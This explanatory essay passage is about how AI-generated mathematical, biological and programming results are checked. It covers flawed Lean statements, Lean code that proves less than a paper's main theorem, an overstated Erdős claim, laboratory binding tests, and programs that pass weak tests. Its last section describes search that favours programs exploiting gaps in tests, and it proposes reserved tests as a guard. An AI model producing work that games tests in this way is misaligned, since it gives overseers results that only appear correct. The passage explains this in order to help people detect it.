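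The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a faulty definition leaves a famous theorem with nothing to apply to, a model could prove the formal version in a few lines without solving the real problem. Similarly, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is prime, which is true because no such number exists.

People have to read very little for the Riemann proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements one condition at a time. In words, Mathlib's version is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is one half. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, since the function is zero at −2.

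The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it the value of about −0.977 there. The first formal version of the Riemann hypothesis left out the exception for 1, and two mathematicians noticed the omission. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recall that if the assigned value had been 0, the statement without the exception would have been trivially false. Because the value isn't 0, the exception makes no difference.

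For other theorems, people have to read much more to check the statement. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of one kind of algebra. The definitions needed to state it take about 5,600 lines. The Xena post reports that its writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The proof is some reassurance, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and impossible to prove.

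A formal proof can also be correct but cover less than a reader assumes. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed solution to an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the main result.

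### Solutions that were already in print

A proof checker also accepts proofs that someone else published long ago. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. The site listed them as open only because Bloom didn't know of a published solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that solved them. Weil deleted the post.

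The solutions were valid but not new, so this was retrieval rather than new work. It was still useful because the papers were hard to find and some used different terms from the website. Running the proofs through Lean would not have exposed the mistake of taking them for new, so someone had to know the literature or ask the person who kept the list.

Mathematicians could more easily tell that the cap set result was new because they had kept track of the largest known size. Novelty can also be easier to judge when a problem is famous, since mathematicians would know if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, had already been published. Obscure problems have neither advantage, so a valid solution needs a careful literature search before anyone calls it new.

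AI systems have since helped solve Erdős problems that really were open. Lean's news page lists human–AI proofs of several in January 2026, along with formal versions. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart.

### When the check is a laboratory test

Computers can't check every useful property. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, a report on proteins that its general-purpose models designed to attach to chosen target molecules. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. According to UA.News, which summarised a news report in *Nature*, about 11% of the designs bound.

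With a success rate of 11%, 20 independent designs would have a 90% chance of including at least one that binds, and 40 would have a 99% chance. A laboratory can therefore make good use of a model that is wrong eight or nine times out of ten. But these figures are optimistic for any particular target, because the 11% is an average over all the designs, some targets may be much harder than others, and designs based on the same idea may all fail together.

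Each laboratory test also costs far more than running a program, so researchers can't make a million attempts. They have to use software to choose which designs to make, and any good designs it rejects go untested. A positive test shows only that the protein binds. Researchers would need further experiments to find out whether it has a useful effect in cells or is safe as a drug.

### When wrong answers pass

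Most computer programs have no formal proof of correctness. Developers run them on a limited set of tests, and a wrong program can pass if the tests miss its mistake. Suppose one in 1,000 sampled programs is correct and always passes, while 1% of the wrong ones pass too. If the search stops at the first program that passes, that program will be wrong about 91% of the time.

| Maximum attempts | A program passes | The program that passes is correct |
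|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% of the time | 0.1% of the time |
| 100 | 67% | 6% |
| 1,000 | almost always | 9% |
| 5,000 | almost always | 9% |

More attempts raise the real success rate at first, but never above about 9%, because ten incorrect programs pass the tests for every correct one. Someone who looked only at the test results would think that 1,000 attempts solve the problem.

Rejecting more bad candidates helps much more, as it does with the filters for scientific concepts. If the tests let through only one in 10,000 wrong programs, about 91% of the programs that pass are correct.

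*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) shows the same problem in real tests. Jiawei Liu and colleagues expanded the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, about 80-fold, and many programs that had passed the original tests failed. The measured success rate fell by up to 19.3% with one attempt per exercise and by up to 28.9% with 100. The models are old, but the larger drop with more attempts is what one would expect if extra sampling finds more false passes.

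A search like FunSearch can make false passes more common as it runs. If a program gets a high score by exploiting a gap in the tests, the software puts that program into later prompts, and the model produces more like it.

Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of the search and running them only on the final candidates. If a program does well on the tests used in the search but fails the reserved ones, it has probably exploited a gap in those used in the search. The reserved tests lose their value if developers keep repeating the search until a program passes them, because they then become part of the selection.
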